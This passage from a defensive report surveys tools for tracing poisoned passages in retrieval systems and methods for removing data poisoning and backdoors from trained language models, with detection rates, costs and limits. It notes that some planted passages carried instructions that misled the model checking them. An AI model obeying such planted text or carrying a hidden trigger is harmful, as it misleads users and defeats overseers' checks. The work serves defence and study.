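The five steps work only if somebody knows which page to remove. Often the company has only a complaint about an answer and must trace the answer back to the page. RAGForensics, a tool described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), starts from the question and the reported answer. It retrieves the top passages and asks a language model whether each one makes that answer more likely. It removes those that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check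 until it has enough harmless passages to fill the results.

In tests with three attacks on three question sets, RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of passages correctly. It can also help distinguish poisoning from an ordinary model error. If the assistant's answer is still 400 dollars after the tool has removed every suspicious passage, the mistake probably came from the model. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim only to cause random wrong answers, because those answers have no clear link to the planted text.

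Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, later found a larger gap when they tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, it missed 61 to 80 per cent of the planted passages, and after its clean-up the attacks still worked 68 to 93 per cent of the time. The planted passages contained instructions that misled the language model that checked them.

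The same paper introduces RAGOrigin, which does not ask a model for its opinion of a passage. It gives each candidate passage u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. SC measures how well a language model predicts the question from the passage, and GC measures how well it predicts the bad answer from the passage and the question. The tool puts all three on a common scale, averages them, splits the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and treats the high-scoring group as poison.

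RAGOrigin classified at least 97 per cent of passages correctly in nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and removing the passages it flagged reduced the attacks' success rate to 1 per cent or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost at most 0.04 US cents in model fees. RAGForensics costs about the same.

Both tools flag whole passages. If someone has changed one figure in a genuine travel policy, deleting the whole chunk also removes the correct rules around it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) therefore describes a system that looks for the responsible words. It logs the exact text the model receives with every question. After a complaint, it hides one chunk at a time and reruns the question. If the answer is no longer 400 dollars, the hidden chunk was probably responsible. The system then repeats the process with sentences and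 phrases inside that chunk, and keeps halving the most suspect phrase until only a few characters remain.

A round of this search tests at most five chunks, five sentences and 12 phrases before the final halving. A round often takes just one rerun, because the system first tries hiding only the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it.

Cui and Liu scored the overlap between the words the system reported and the words the attacker had planted. The average F1 score was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The reported words are normally just the wrong answer as it appears in the chunk, so a simple text search could find many of them. The tests also counted only responses that matched a planted answer. With the Gemma model on MS MARCO, 29 to 48 per cent of responses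 gave an answer that matched no planted one. The method assumes that one or a few continuous pieces of text are responsible for the wrong answer. Cui and Liu did not test whether a repair still works after the pipeline rebuilds the index.

All three tools depend on somebody reporting the bad answer, and an employee who is pleased with a 400-dollar limit may not report it. The tools also depend on honest reports. The employee who planted the page could report the correct answer, 150 dollars, as an error, and a tracing tool would then identify the genuine policy as the cause. A person should therefore review what the tool flags before anyone deletes it.

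### Unlearning in a trained model

A trained model does not store its training examples as separate entries that can be deleted. Machine unlearning instead tries to adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain examples, at a fraction of the cost of retraining. Retraining a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

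In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained to judge film reviews. They made the conditions favourable by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining without the poison.

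Further training on clean images repaired most of the damage from poison meant to lower overall accuracy. With 2.5 per cent of the images poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent after full retraining. Further training usually failed against poison that targeted particular inputs.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. It also moves them at right angles to the updates from clean examples, so training on clean data hardly pushes them back.

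Both models were tiny by current standards, and newer evidence on removing backdoors is more encouraging. *BackFlush* (2026) describes adding extra backdoor data to a language model and then removing its effect, which also removes the original backdoor. It reports that about 1 per cent of attacks still succeeded afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed near 99 per cent. This is compatible with the right-angle explanation, because the method doesn't rely on clean examples alone. Clean fine-tuning also weakened some backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But a planted preference for one hotel chain has no trigger, so methods that remove backdoors may not remove it.

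*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that standard benchmarks can give a false sense of progress. Pawelczyk and colleagues found, for example, that most of the eight methods did well on a common privacy test even though the poison was still affecting the model. The test checks whether a model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had been trained on them.

### Retraining when some of the poison is still unknown

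Retraining removes poison for certain only if the developer has found all of it. Let γ be the share identified:

γ = (identified poisoned examples) / (all poisoned examples)

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that, in tests where an attacker had manipulated 1 per cent of the data, retraining failed even when 80 per cent of the manipulated data had been identified (γ = 0.8). Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poison teaches the new model the same trigger. Suppose an attacker plants 500 of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues tested, and the developer finds half. The other 250 are still enough to create the backdoor. If the developer finds 80 per cent, 100 remain, which was too few to create the backdoor in those tests.

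Unlearning can occasionally do better than retraining here. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tests, one method removed a simple backdoor with only 10 per cent of the poisoned data identified. The method weakens the weights that matter most to the known examples, and other examples of the same backdoor may depend on the same weights. This success is not typical, and according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly once γ falls below 0.8.

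A developer can also try to trace the model's bad output to its training data. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* estimates how strongly each training example contributed to an output, then alters the input and looks for examples whose influence drops sharply. Retraining without those examples removed the poison in three attacks on image models. Searching a corpus of billions of web pages this way would be a far larger task.

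In principle, a developer can save money by restarting from a clean checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model saw any poison. This requires a record of which documents the model saw at each point, a cleaned corpus, and enough computing power to repeat everything after the checkpoint, including post-training. If N planted documents are scattered at random through a training run, the model meets the first one, on average, after

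1 / (N + 1)

of the run. For 250 documents, that is 0.4 per cent, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all of the training. A checkpoint is much more useful when the poison entered during fine-tuning, because the base model is then clean and only the later stages need repeating.

### How reversible the damage is

| | Retrieval index | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Minutes, once the connector has copied the page | Months or longer, until a new model is trained and released |
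| Detectability | Logs can show which passages the model received, but somebody must notice the bad answer | No log links an answer to training documents, and routine tests can miss a trigger |
| Cost of removal | Seconds to delete chunks; hours if a model must rewrite merged summaries | Up to the cost of a full training run; less for unlearning or for poisoned fine-tuning |
| Certainty of removal | High for the index itself, since an operator can compare it with a fresh one; lower for caches, notes and backups | High only after retraining without any of the poison; unlearning gives no such assurance |
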